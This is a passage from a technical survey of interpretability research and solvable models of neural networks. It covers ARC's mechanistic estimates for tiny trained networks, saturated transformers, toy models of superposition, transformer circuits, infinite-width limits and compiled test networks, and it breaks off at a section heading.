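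ARC set p, q, r and s to 1 by hand, which gives a version that makes no errors. Its score for position 0 is u′ − v′ and its score for position 1 is v′ − u′. For example, if x₀ = −0.5 and x₁ = 2, the hidden state (u, v) is (0, 0.5) after the first number. The second update gives ReLU(0.5 + 2) = 2.5 and ReLU(−0.5 − 2) = 0, so the final hidden state is (2.5, 0). The scores are then 2.5 and −2.5, and the model picks position 0, which holds −0.5. For any input, the final state is (ReLU(x₁ − x₀), ReLU(x₀ − x₁)) and the scores are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁, so the answer is always correct.

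### Mechanistic estimates and surprise accounting

One can derive the figure of 1 in 13,000 without running the ten-parameter network. ARC calls this a mechanistic estimate, meaning an estimate of the network's accuracy or loss deduced from its weights rather than inferred from a sample of inputs. A mechanistic estimate can be poor. For example, 10 per cent would count as a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy of a network that chooses among ten positions, even if made before looking at the network. ARC therefore uses two ways to tell good estimates from bad ones.

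The practical test compares the estimate with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. If a network is right 95.3 per cent of the time, 10,000 random inputs give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, so a mechanistic estimate that takes as much computation as 10,000 runs has to be at least that close. ARC conjectures that some method can always match sampling, given suitable extra information about the network, and calls this the matching sampling principle. For the ten-parameter network, a handful of operations gave an estimate as accurate as tens of thousands of samples would.

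The stricter standard is surprise accounting, which adds up the bits of surprise in every fact an explanation relies on that might have turned out otherwise. A yes-or-no check adds one bit, and finding two numbers equal to within 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹) adds 11 bits. The total also includes any surprise left over in the network's actual accuracy.

| Step in the explanation | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the 10 parameters, and whether each of the 4 weights in A exceeds 1 in size | 14 |
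| Which coefficient is larger in each of the 4 wedges away from the ties | 4 |
| Near-equality of the coefficients in the 2 wedges that contain the ties | 22 |
| Remaining surprise in the accuracy | about 0 |
| Total | about 40 |

ARC counts a network as fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network during training. ARC says 40 bits "plausibly" meets this standard, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. The total could be four bits lower, because comparing the coefficients away from the ties only repeats the comparison of p, q, r and s with 1.

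Unusually, the standard does not require human understanding. Researchers who study the internals of networks mostly aim for a partial, human understanding, whereas the goal in ARC's *Competing with sampling* is a "full, algorithmic understanding". The advantage is that an explanation can't meet the standard just by sounding right. To get the error rate from the weights, it has to be faithful at least to the parts of the mechanism that cause errors and account for how they combine.

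### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network in the family has four hidden units and 32 parameters. It takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. Going through its regions one by one would already take too many bits, so ARC used approximate symmetries to treat similar regions together. The resulting estimates roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less certain of this than it is for the smaller one. The analysis again led to a better hand-built network, which is 99.99 per cent accurate.

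The network that researchers have not yet been able to explain has 16 hidden units and 432 parameters, reads ten numbers, and is 95.3 per cent accurate. Over a whole sequence it evaluates 160 ReLUs, each of which can be active or inactive, compared with four in the smallest network. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so checking every region would take far more bits than the weights contain.

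ARC looked for features instead and found some that are easy to follow. Two of the units, which ARC numbers 2 and 4, keep a running maximum between them. If m is the value of unit 2, g that of unit 4 and x the next number, their updates are approximately

m′ = ReLU(m + g)
g′ = ReLU(x − (m + g))

For the sequence 3, 1, 5, the pair (m, g) goes from (0, 0) to (0, 3), (3, 0) and (3, 2), and the sum m + g is always the largest number so far. A trained network learned to compute this with b + ReLU(a − b), the first recipe for the larger of two numbers, spread over two units and two time steps.

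Three more units build on these. Unit 7 holds the running maximum minus the latest number. Unit 6 does the same but leaves the second-latest number out of the maximum, and unit 1 leaves out the third-latest. Leave-one-out maxima are useful because if leaving out a number lowers the maximum, that number was the largest, and the lowered maximum is the second-largest. ARC extended the idea to a hand-made network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99 per cent of the time.

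This hand-made network is more accurate than the trained one but doesn't explain it. It needs 22 hidden units where the trained network has 16, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to its parts. The 11 trained units that ARC has not decoded mostly have dense connections to one another. The formulas for the five decoded units are only approximate, and ARC has not worked out how their errors add up. An estimate of the trained network's accuracy would have to include all of this, since those approximations may well account for the mistakes it makes 4.7 per cent of the time. ARC expects that a solution would have to combine features with the region-by-region approach and be mostly automated. It published an open challenge to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically, and to do so as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. To keep an estimate from succeeding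 by luck, ARC suggests averaging the error over many copies of the network with noise added to the weights.

### Progress since January 2026

Going by ARC's own statements, the challenge is still unmet. Jacob Hilton, a researcher there, wrote in a later forum comment that progress on these networks had been "fairly marginal" and that "we are not much closer" to meeting it. When one reader described several patterns in the activations, Hilton asked for what was still missing, an estimate of the accuracy that deduces the correlations between units from the weights instead of just observing them in runs. He still presented the networks as uninterpreted in his talk *Miniature mathematical mysteries* on 31 August 2026.

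ARC has made more progress on untrained networks. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described a method for estimating the average output of a network with random weights. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates an approximate distribution for the activations layer by layer, without running the network on examples. For a wide enough network of fixed depth, it needs fewer arithmetic operations than sampling to reach a given accuracy, by a factor proportional to the width. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling with computation ranging over seven orders of magnitude, in some cases using less than a hundredth of the operations. Its actual running time was often longer, because ARC had not optimised the code.

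The method did even better on rare outputs. An event with a probability of one in a million will probably not turn up in 10,000 samples, so sampling gives almost no information about it. Using about as much compute as N samples, ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N with a relative error below 30 per cent. This makes it attractive for safety research, where the concern is a harmful output too rare to appear in any test.

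The method does not carry over to AlgZoo, because it assumes that the activations roughly follow a bell curve and tracks only the most important departures from it. This approximation is good when the weights are random, but training can make particular, more complicated departures matter, and the method would need a way to identify which ones to track. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), conjectures that a mechanistic method can match any other kind of estimate given the training history. Research towards this is ongoing, and the conjecture has not been established.

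ARC says that its methods break down as layers are added, even for random networks, and it has started a public contest to improve on them. Hilton reports that the best entries in the warm-up round combined variants of ARC's method with small trained networks that correct its estimates. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the current round uses networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep and accepts entries until 17 October 2026.

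### Sending the weights to infinity

Multiplying every weight of a bias-free ReLU network by a positive constant c only scales the output, by c^L for L layers of weights, and leaves its direction the same. Scaling changes the behavior of functions that level off much more. For example, an attention head's weights add up to one, so scaling up its scores can only make the weights more lopsided.

Suppose an attention head gives three positions the scores 2, 1 and 1. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 2.72, and dividing by their total gives attention weights of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. If the scores are ten times larger, the weights become 0.9999, 0.00005 and 0.00005, so the head copies almost entirely from the first position. Tied scores remain tied when scaled, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give weights of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, and in the limit the two leading positions get half each. A near-tie eventually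 disappears, but this takes more scaling. If scores of 2, 1.9 and 1 are multiplied by ten, the two leading positions get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the first position gets nearly all the weight only when the scores are multiplied by a hundred.

The saturated network is the result of carrying this to the limit throughout. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, define it as

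sf(x; θ) = lim f(x; cθ) as c → ∞

wherever the limit exists, with θ standing for all the weights. Each attention head in it averages equally over the positions that share the highest score and ignores the rest. If one position has the highest score, the head looks up that position. If all positions tie, it takes an average over the whole text, which allows the network to count. For instance, a network can check that a string has as many a's as b's by averaging +1 for each a and −1 for each b. Theorists can describe such a network in the terms they use for simple computing machines, which is seldom possible for a network with graded weights.

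The usefulness of this limit depends on how close training comes to it. Merrill and colleagues examined 104 saved stages in the training of T5, a Google language model with 220 million parameters. They measured the norm of the weights, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The norm grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, while the direction of the weight vector settled down. The definition requires a stable direction because multiplying every weight by the same factor changes only the norm. The norm also grew in smaller language models that they trained themselves.

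They explain the square root with Pythagoras's theorem. If each update is at right angles to the current weights, then

‖θₜ₊₁‖² = ‖θₜ‖² + ‖δₜ‖²

where δₜ is the update. If the updates have a roughly constant length, the squared norm grows by a roughly constant amount per step, so the norm itself grows like √t. In T5, the cosine of the angle between update and weights rose to about 0.15 early on and then fell to near zero, which fits. The explanation depends on the training settings. Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights a little at every step, can stop the growth if it is strong enough. In short preliminary runs, the norm still grew at a standard setting of 0.01.

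### How close trained transformers come

To measure saturation directly, Merrill and colleagues multiplied all of a model's weights by 1,000, ran the original and scaled versions on the same 100 sentences, and compared their activations layer by layer. Scaling the weights mostly stretches a transformer's activations, so they compared the activations' directions, using the cosine of the angle between them.

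In the final layer, the cosine was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet, another language model of that generation. For RoBERTa it was 0.65, but 0.94 one layer earlier. BERT, which has nearly the same design as RoBERTa but was trained for less time, had a lower cosine. Versions with random weights scored about zero, except for T5. The small models that Merrill and colleagues trained reached 1.00.

The saturated version is therefore a good approximation of the small models. However, a cosine of 0.9 still corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees, with 19 per cent of one vector's squared length perpendicular to the other. At a cosine of 0.65, the perpendicular share is 58 per cent. The cosines also compare activations rather than predictions, and a modest change in the final activations can change which word the model predicts.

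To see what saturated heads do, Merrill and colleagues scaled up the weights of the small models and counted how many positions each head attended to. Most heads attended either to about one position, as a lookup would, or to about 41, the average for a head that attends equally to every position it can. In the more accurate of two model designs, a few heads fell in between. Merrill and colleagues left the function of these heads for later study.

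### What the limit discards

With scores of 2, 1 and 1, a head gives 42 per cent of its attention weight to the two lower-scoring positions. If the values at the three positions are 10, 4 and 4, the head outputs 7.5, while its saturated version outputs 10. Lowering the top score from 2 to 1.5 would reduce the head's output to 6.7 and leave the saturated output at 10. The trained network's attention weights can reflect how much better one match is than another, whereas the saturated weights reflect only which match is best. The same graded weighting pulled the attention-style average of 1 and 0.8 below the exact maximum.

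The length of the text also matters. The following table gives the attention weight on a single best match when every other position has the lower score.

| Positions in the text | Scores 2 and 1 | Scores 20 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.9999 |
| 101 | 0.026 | 0.995 |
| 10,001 | 0.0003 | 0.69 |
| 1,000,001 | 0.000003 | 0.02 |

If the attention scores go to infinity first, the best match gets all the weight in a text of any length, but if the text grows first while the scores stay fixed, the best match gets almost none. The same dilution occurs when a long run of one repeated word takes most of the weight from the other tokens in a prompt. A real network has finite weights and reads finite texts, so neither order of limits describes it by default. Merrill and colleagues compared their models on single sentences, and a head that looks nearly saturated on a sentence could be close to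 plain averaging on a book.

Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, worked out what happens when both grow together. They multiply all scores by a sharpness β and treat the positions as random directions in a space of d dimensions. A position scores higher the more closely it points in the direction that the head is looking for. Only positions whose scores, before the multiplication, are within roughly 1/β of the highest possible score get comparable weights, and among n positions their number is about

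n β^(−(d − 1)/2)

up to a constant. If β grows slowly, this number increases without limit and the head averages over ever more near-matches. If β grows fast, the number falls towards zero and the single closest match takes everything, as in the saturated network. In between, when β grows like n^(2/(d − 1)), a handful of positions share the weight, in proportions that vary from text to text. In five dimensions the number is n/β², so a text 100 times longer needs a sharpness ten times greater to keep the same number of positions in play.

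The saturated network describes only the case where a single position dominates the attention. Bruno and colleagues consider the case where a few positions share it more important, because the head is then selective but still combines information. Their theorems concern random contexts, not measured attention in trained models, and other idealised models of the text give different rates for β, such as the logarithm of n. Bruno and colleagues take this disagreement as evidence that the right rate depends on how the scores of competing positions are distributed. Developers of long-context models already adjust the scores to keep attention from flattening.

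To test which heads in a model rely on graded attention weights, a researcher could multiply one head's attention scores by 2, then 4, then 8, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and repeat this on texts of different lengths. The output of a head that already attends to only one position should hardly change. If a head's output shifts at the first doubling and the model's predictions get worse, the saturated network is the wrong simplification for that head.

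## Training problems simplified until they can be solved

A task that takes one sentence to state can still produce a network that nobody can explain, as ARC's 432-parameter network shows. Researchers have had more success when they simplify the training problem until they can work out the best network on paper before training one. They usually do this by taking one quantity to an extreme, such as how rarely a feature occurs, the number of layers, or the number of units per layer.

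### Two features in one dimension

A layer with one dimension seems to have room for only one feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that it can hold two if both are rare. Superposition is the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions, by letting their directions overlap. The toy model squeezes a list of n feature values, x, into m numbers and then tries to restore the list:

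h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature, and b is a list of constants. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, with each feature weighted by its importance.

This example has two equally important features and one dimension. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other. An active feature has a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and an inactive one is 0.

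The network could store the first feature and ignore the second, with W = (1, 0). It then restores the first exactly. For the second it can only output a constant, and the best constant is the mean, p/2. Since the average square of a feature is p/3, this costs

p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4

It could also store the two features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0. Then h is x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If the first feature is 0.8 and the second is inactive, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which are both right. Errors occur only when both features are active. With values of 0.8 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is off by 0.3, the smaller value. Both features are active with probability p², and the average square of the smaller of two uniform numbers is 1/6, so the cost is

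p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3

| p | Store one, guess the other | Store both in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0160 | 0.0008 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |

Superposition has a lower loss than the alternative whenever p is below 4/7. At p = 0.05, its loss is about a nineteenth as large, because the two features are both active in only one input out of 400. At p = 1, both are always active, and its loss is four times as large. Its relative advantage grows like 1/p as p approaches 0.

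The figure of 4/7 comes from comparing only these two fixed solutions. A trained network may have columns of W with other lengths or a non-zero b, so it need not switch at exactly that point. The switching point also depends on the features' relative importance. If the second feature counts for only a tenth as much as the first, the same comparison puts the switch at p = 0.16.

Elhage and colleagues calculated the loss of such fixed solutions over a range of rarities and importances, and trained ten networks at each point in that range. In both cases, the best strategy changed abruptly between regions.

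None of this works without the ReLU. A linear network with W = (1, −1) would output −0.8 for the inactive feature in the example above. Even with the best constants, its loss would be twice that of storing one feature, whatever the value of p.

### From the toy model to language models

With more features, the arrangements become more elaborate. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store 20 features in five dimensions. When the features were always active, the networks kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks first stored some in opposite pairs and then used other shapes.

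Five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5 per cent of the time, form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature leaks about 31 per cent of its value into each neighbour. The network removes most of this leakage by adding slightly negative constants. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature much rarer, the pentagon stretched and then collapsed into two opposite pairs, and the network no longer represented the fifth feature.

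They thought there was a good chance that this geometry was partly peculiar to the toy model, and said it was "very unclear" what would generalise to real networks. They also guessed, more broadly, that real networks noisily simulate much larger ones in which every feature has its own neuron. This would explain why single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. It also led researchers to expect that a large model's activations hold far more features than dimensions, and that a method for expressing activations as sums of a few directions could recover those features.

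The best-known early evidence for this comes from *Towards Monosemanticity*, published in October 2023 on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability researchers post their work. It used a sparse autoencoder to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. This result is what the toy model would suggest, but the test was not very severe, because a sparse autoencoder breaks any activations down into features, whether or not the model uses those features. Researchers can check the answer in the toy model because they chose the features themselves. Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, which is one reason researchers now also test autoencoders on synthetic data.

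Two of the toy model's assumptions are also unrealistic. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, a follow-up from the same group, pointed out that the original study covered only networks with unlimited training data, which gain nothing by memorising particular examples. The basic model also treats features as independent, whereas in real text they tend to occur together. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, cite more recent studies that trace the geometry of features to correlations in the data. The toy model's pentagons are therefore a poor guide to the shapes to expect in a language model.

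A further difficulty appears when researchers try to read the connections between features. In the two-feature network, WᵀW is

| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| To feature 1 | 1 | −1 |
| To feature 2 | −1 | 1 |

The −1 entries are there only because the two features share one dimension. They seem to show that each feature suppresses the other, but the features are independent in the data. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, describe weights of this kind as a central issue for explaining how a model works in general. They say they studied attribution graphs, which explain a model's behaviour on one example at a time, mainly to avoid such weights. So even a complete and correct list of features would not be enough to work out a large model's mechanism, because some of the apparent connections between features would serve no useful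 function.

### Transformers with no layers, one layer and two

Depth has a more obvious extreme, since a transformer can have no layers at all. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, started from this case. What remains is an embedding matrix W_E, which turns the current token into a list of numbers, and an unembedding matrix W_U, which turns that list into a score for every possible next token:

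scores = W_U W_E t

Here t is a list with a 1 for the current token and 0 for every other token. The formula doesn't depend on earlier tokens, so the model can learn only how often each token follows another. Counting pairs of adjacent tokens in the training text gives the ideal answer. If "Obama" follows "Barack" nine times out of ten, the ideal model gives it a probability of 0.9 after "Barack", whatever the rest of the text is about.

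A trained model only approximates this table. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 2.5 billion entries, while two matrices with 500 numbers per token together have 50 million weights.

One attention layer, without MLPs, adds a term for each head and each position j that the head can attend to:

scores = W_U W_E t + Σ aⱼ W_U W_OV W_E tⱼ

An attention head gives position j the weight aⱼ and applies the matrix W_OV to whatever it copies. If researchers record the attention weights in one run and hold them fixed in the next, the scores become a weighted sum over the tokens in the text, so they can multiply out the matrices and read the results as tables.

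Each entry in these tables involves an earlier token, the current token and a possible next token. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", a head might raise the score of "mind". Elhage and colleagues call such a triple a skip-trigram because any number of tokens may lie between the first two.

The formula also predicts a particular kind of mistake. How strongly a head attends to an earlier token depends on both that token and the current one, but what the head then adds to the scores depends only on the earlier token. A single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must therefore also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights of their one-layer models. These errors are better evidence for the formula than a model's correct predictions would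 be, because many mechanisms could produce "keep … in mind" but few would also favour "keep … in bay".

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" says that no "algorithmic mystery" is left in a one-layer model, but compares this understanding to having the weights of a giant linear regression. One can look up any weight, but there are too many to keep in one's head. Summaries help a little. For example, by one measure, ten of the twelve heads in one model were mostly copying, meaning that attending to a token raised the probability of the same token coming next.

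In a two-layer model, second-layer heads can use the output of first-layer heads. Most second-layer heads in the model that Elhage and colleagues analysed made little use of this and behaved like extra skip-trigram heads. The exceptions were induction heads. Unlike heads in a one-layer model, which copy a token only to places where the training text makes it plausible, induction heads do not depend on learned statistics about which tokens go together.

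Large models also form many induction heads, so these small models were useful for learning what to look for, but they were a worse guide to how much those heads matter. Yin and Steinhardt later found that large models rely more on function vector heads than on induction heads when they learn a task from examples. The small models in the 2021 paper also had no MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The paper calls this omission a major weakness.

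### Looking for the direct path

Every transformer contains the zero-layer model. Each layer adds its output to a running total that starts with the current token's embedding, so the embedding also reaches the unembedding without passing through any layer. Elhage and colleagues call this the direct path. It contributes W_U W_E t, the same expression as in the zero-layer model.

One way to look for it is to multiply the two matrices in a trained model and inspect the largest entries. Another is a series of ablations that separates paths by their length:

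1. Run the model normally and save every head's attention weights.
2. Run it again with those weights fixed. Save each head's output but add zero to the running total in its place, so that only the direct path reaches the end. Record the loss.
3. Run it again, and this time add the outputs saved in the previous run. This allows paths through one head. Record the loss, and repeat for longer paths.

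The drop in loss from one run to the next is the contribution of paths of that length. In the two-layer model, paths through two heads in a row contributed little beyond the direct path and the individual heads. The layers can still interact substantially through where heads attend. Because the procedure keeps the attention weights fixed, it leaves intact any influence that a first-layer head has on where a second-layer head attends, and induction heads depend on that influence.

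In a full model, we should not expect the direct path to match the table of pair counts. Attention heads and MLPs also predict common pairs, so the direct path only has to supply what they leave out. According to Elhage and colleagues, it often seems to hold pairs that general grammar rules don't cover, such as "Barack" and "Obama".

Some models cannot store the table in the direct path. If a model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so that W_U is the transpose of W_E, W_U W_E is symmetric. The direct path would therefore have to raise the score of "Barack" after "Obama" exactly as much as it raises the score of "Obama" after "Barack". The other parts of the model must then correct for this.

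The zero-layer case therefore shows that the direct path in any transformer can respond only to the current token. Comparing W_U W_E with pair counts can't measure how much a particular model uses this path. Ablating the path's contribution to the final scores in an otherwise normal run would be more informative.

### Infinitely many units

Width is the quantity that theorists have studied most. Consider a network with n hidden units,

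f(x) = (1/√n) Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ · x)

where the weights aᵢ and wᵢ start as random numbers of ordinary size. Positive and negative terms mostly cancel, so the sum is about √n in size, and dividing by √n gives an output of ordinary size.

Unlike the random start, training can push all the units in a helpful direction at once. If each unit's contribution to the sum changes by 1/√n, the n changes add up to √n, and dividing by √n leaves a change of about 1 in the output. With 100 units, each contribution has to change by about 10 per cent, and with 10,000 units, by about 1 per cent. As the number of units goes to infinity, the change in each one goes to zero, but the network still learns the task.

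Since the weights barely move, theorists can replace the network with a straight-line approximation around its starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient ∇f lists how strongly the output responds to a small change in each weight. It stays fixed throughout training, so learning reduces to a form of linear regression. All that matters about two inputs is how similar their gradients are, as measured by the neural tangent kernel:

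K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

If training minimises squared error in small steps, K and the training examples determine the final predictions. Theorists can therefore calculate these predictions without training the network.

The answer has a serious drawback for interpretability, because the network it describes learns no features. The hidden activations for any given input are the same after training as before, so a sparse autoencoder applied to the hidden layer would give the same result for the trained network as for the random initial one. Theorists call this lazy training.

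Dividing by n instead of √n means that each of the n units has to change by about 1 to move the output by 1, however large n is. The features therefore keep changing even at infinite width, which theorists call the rich regime. "The infinite-width limit" can refer to at least two limiting cases with opposite implications for features, so a researcher has to know which one a real network resembles.

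### Comparing the limits with finite networks

Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment from 2019 in which a single finite network shows both kinds of training. A network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate a smaller one with three, on two-dimensional inputs. Only a multiplier on the output varied. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions used by the three original units. With a multiplier of 30, they hardly moved. The error fell in both cases, so it could not by itself show which network had found the original's features.

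The lazy limit accurately predicts the test error of networks that are close to linear in their weights. It often overestimates how many examples ordinary networks need, because those networks can adapt their features to the task. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that the fine-tuning of language models is nearly lazy, so the limit may be more useful for fine-tuning than for the original training.

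The rich limit underlies a practical set of rules, called the maximal update parameterisation or μP, for adjusting the initial weights and the learning rate (the size of the training steps) as a network gets wider. In transformers trained on a standard text collection, the best learning rate fell as width increased under the usual rules but stayed nearly constant under μP. Developers can therefore tune a small model and use the same settings for a large one. But Simon and colleagues note that the theory doesn't fully explain this success, since real networks are much narrower, relative to the size of their data sets, than the theory assumes. A correct prediction about learning rates also gives little information about which features a network will learn.

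A limit chosen for convenience can remove the behavior being studied, as happens with attention heads. A head's score for a position is a sum of n products, where n is the width, divided by √n. In an untrained network the products are random, so the sum is about √n in size and the score about 1. Some earlier theory divided by n instead because this makes the mathematics easier. With n = 10,000, the scores are then about 0.01 in size, and in the limit of infinite width they are all zero. The head gives every position the same weight, whereas a head in a saturated network attends only to the best match.

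In *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*, Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025) kept the usual division by √n. Other theorists who had kept it assumed infinitely many heads, whereas real models typically have between 1 and 128. Averaging over infinitely many heads makes the outputs follow a bell curve. Sakai and colleagues proved that with a realistic number of heads, the outputs follow a bell curve only when the scores are held fixed. Because the scores are themselves random, the overall distribution has a different shape. Their simulations of finite networks agreed with this once the width was large enough.

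This result covers one layer with random weights. In a trained network the products may no longer cancel, and if they mostly have the same sign, their sum grows like n. Dividing by n would then keep the scores from growing or shrinking with n. So a limit that describes a network poorly before training may describe it better afterwards.

Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, compared infinitely wide transformers with trained finite ones on tasks that have known algorithms. They say a transformer captures a task if it can learn on problems up to some size and then handle larger ones after a little further training. The number of extra examples may grow only with the logarithm of the problem size, so each doubling in size adds the same number of examples. They allow these extra examples because attention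 spreads out as a text gets longer, so even a correct procedure may need readjusting.

Researchers proved that, for a problem of size T, a lazy transformer of infinite width can't capture a task that needs more than roughly T³ steps of computation. With a further assumption about how finite networks approach the limit, the bound drops to about T² and also holds in the rich regime. They then trained finite transformers on six tasks.

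| Task | Does the bound allow capture? | Result in trained transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern | Yes | Captured |
| Sorting | Yes | Captured |
| Finding a three-token string | Yes | Captured on average, with variation between runs |
| Shortest path between two points | Yes | Not captured |
| Maximum flow through a network | Yes | Not captured |
| Parsing with a context-free grammar | No | Not captured |

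The failures on shortest paths and maximum flow are consistent with the theory, because a task can satisfy the bound and still be too hard to learn. But they show that the bound doesn't separate success from failure here. The one failure that the bound correctly predicts is also weak support for the infinite-width analysis, since a finite transformer of fixed size already performs only about T² steps. The analysis extends this limit to transformers of unlimited width.

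### The case for a theory built on solvable problems

Simon and colleagues argue that results of this kind are the beginnings of a scientific theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics. Much of their case rests on an analogy with physics, where solvable problems such as the hydrogen atom and limits such as infinitely many gas particles led physicists to understand much messier systems. They also cite similarities between networks trained in different ways, progress in understanding training settings, and simple empirical laws, such as the steady fall in error as models grow.

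Their main solvable example is the deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several matrices in turn and has no ReLUs. It can only compute linear functions, but its training is not linear in the weights. The smallest case has one input and two weights, a and b, and has to learn to multiply the input by σ. Suppose both weights start equal and small. If s = ab is what the network has learned so far, then training in very small steps gives

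ds/dt = 2s(σ − s)

With a single weight, the equation would be ds/dt = σ − s. The table shows how long each takes to get halfway to σ from s = 0.001.

| σ | One weight | Two weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 6.2 |

A model with one weight takes equally long to learn strong and weak relationships. With two weights, the factor of s makes learning slow at first, and this slow phase is shortest for the strongest relationship. Under suitable starting conditions, the training of a large deep linear network splits into many independent equations like this one, so the network learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Ordinary networks similarly often learn simple functions before complex ones. Simon and colleagues hope that findings from solvable cases will transfer to ordinary networks in this way.

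They also state an assumption behind most work on limits, which they call the Discretization Hypothesis. It says that a finite network approximates an infinite one, much as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. If so, finite size would save computation but generally make performance worse. They say that the hypothesis is unproven, and that a general benefit of finite size that nothing else could provide would refute it.

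Superposition fits this hypothesis in one way, since it reduces accuracy but saves dimensions. But it arises only when features outnumber dimensions. If the width goes to infinity while the number of features stays fixed, every feature can have its own dimension, and the problem that sparse autoencoders are meant to solve need not arise. A better limit for studying superposition would let features and dimensions grow together. Simon and colleagues discuss joint limits in which a ratio stays fixed, and the toy model suggests that one would work here. When features were plentiful in that model, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features the network stored.

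*Quick Paper Review* (2026), a forum post that is the main published criticism of the argument, finds the case for some theory stronger than the case for a broad or useful one, but finds neither convincing. It calls the practical applications weak, arguing that most of the research explains phenomena people already knew about, and that even μP, the notable exception, could have come from experiments or simple toy models. It adds that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm a particular network has learned, and so can't be used to audit that network.

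Simon and colleagues largely concede this last point. They want to predict coarse averages over many weights and examples, and they expect the theory to break down for many small or handcrafted networks. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology, and propose that learning mechanics could help interpretability by working out when its assumptions hold, such as the assumption that features correspond to directions. They answer the objection that their solvable models are far simpler than language models by pointing out that partial theories are already useful for choosing training settings. That is a fair defence of the research programme, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know what one specific model is doing.

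A commenter on the post drew a different lesson from the weak applications, suggesting that the missing complexity may be in the data, since sophisticated theories of learning still explain so little about leading language models. The reviewer was unconvinced that a theory of data would be more useful, and argued that the toy models of superposition had been more productive than all of deep learning theory, since at least one leading AI company uses variants of sparse autoencoders in production. Production use shows that these tools are useful, but it isn't evidence that the features they find are the ones the model uses.

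The toy model supports the commenter's point about data. Its solution depends on p, the importance of each feature and whether features occur together, all of which the researcher chose. To make the same calculation for a language model, someone would have to measure these quantities in ordinary text, which requires first knowing what the model's features are.

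## Networks built with a known mechanism to test the tools

Researchers can test their interpretability tools on a network whose mechanism they have chosen themselves. A tool that misidentifies the mechanism is faulty, but one that identifies it correctly may still fail on other networks.

If a tool fails on a network built with a known mechanism, that is strong evidence against the tool, provided that the network is no harder to explain than a real one. Success shows only that the tool works on networks of that kind. The more of a network its builders specify, the surer they are of the right answer, but the less the network resembles one that learned from data.

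### Programs written into weights

Tracr, a compiler published in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. For example, one program reports, at each position in a text, what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. It needs one stored number per position, which is 1 for an x and 0 for anything else, and one attention head that averages these numbers by giving every position the same score.

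| Position | Token | Stored number | Output of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | y | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | x | 1 | 0.75 |

The program also determines the result of every intervention. If a researcher changes the stored number at position 2 from 0 to 1, the output at position 4 must rise from 0.75 to 1, so a tool that predicts any other result is wrong about this network.

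Compiled networks are unusually tidy, with no superposition, because each variable in the program has its own directions. A tool that looks for one variable per direction could therefore work perfectly on them and still fail on a language model.

The networks in InterpBench, a 2024 benchmark, are less tidy. Its makers specified a circuit and then trained a network to respond to interventions as the circuit would. The resulting weights look more natural, but working out exactly what the known mechanism includes takes more care. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ten of these networks in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. In one of them, the listed circuit has 30 connections, but keeping only those can leave out part of the computation. They instead kept all 587 outgoing connections of the listed components, and this version gave the same answers as the benchmark's own version.

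### Does the usual score pick the better circuit?

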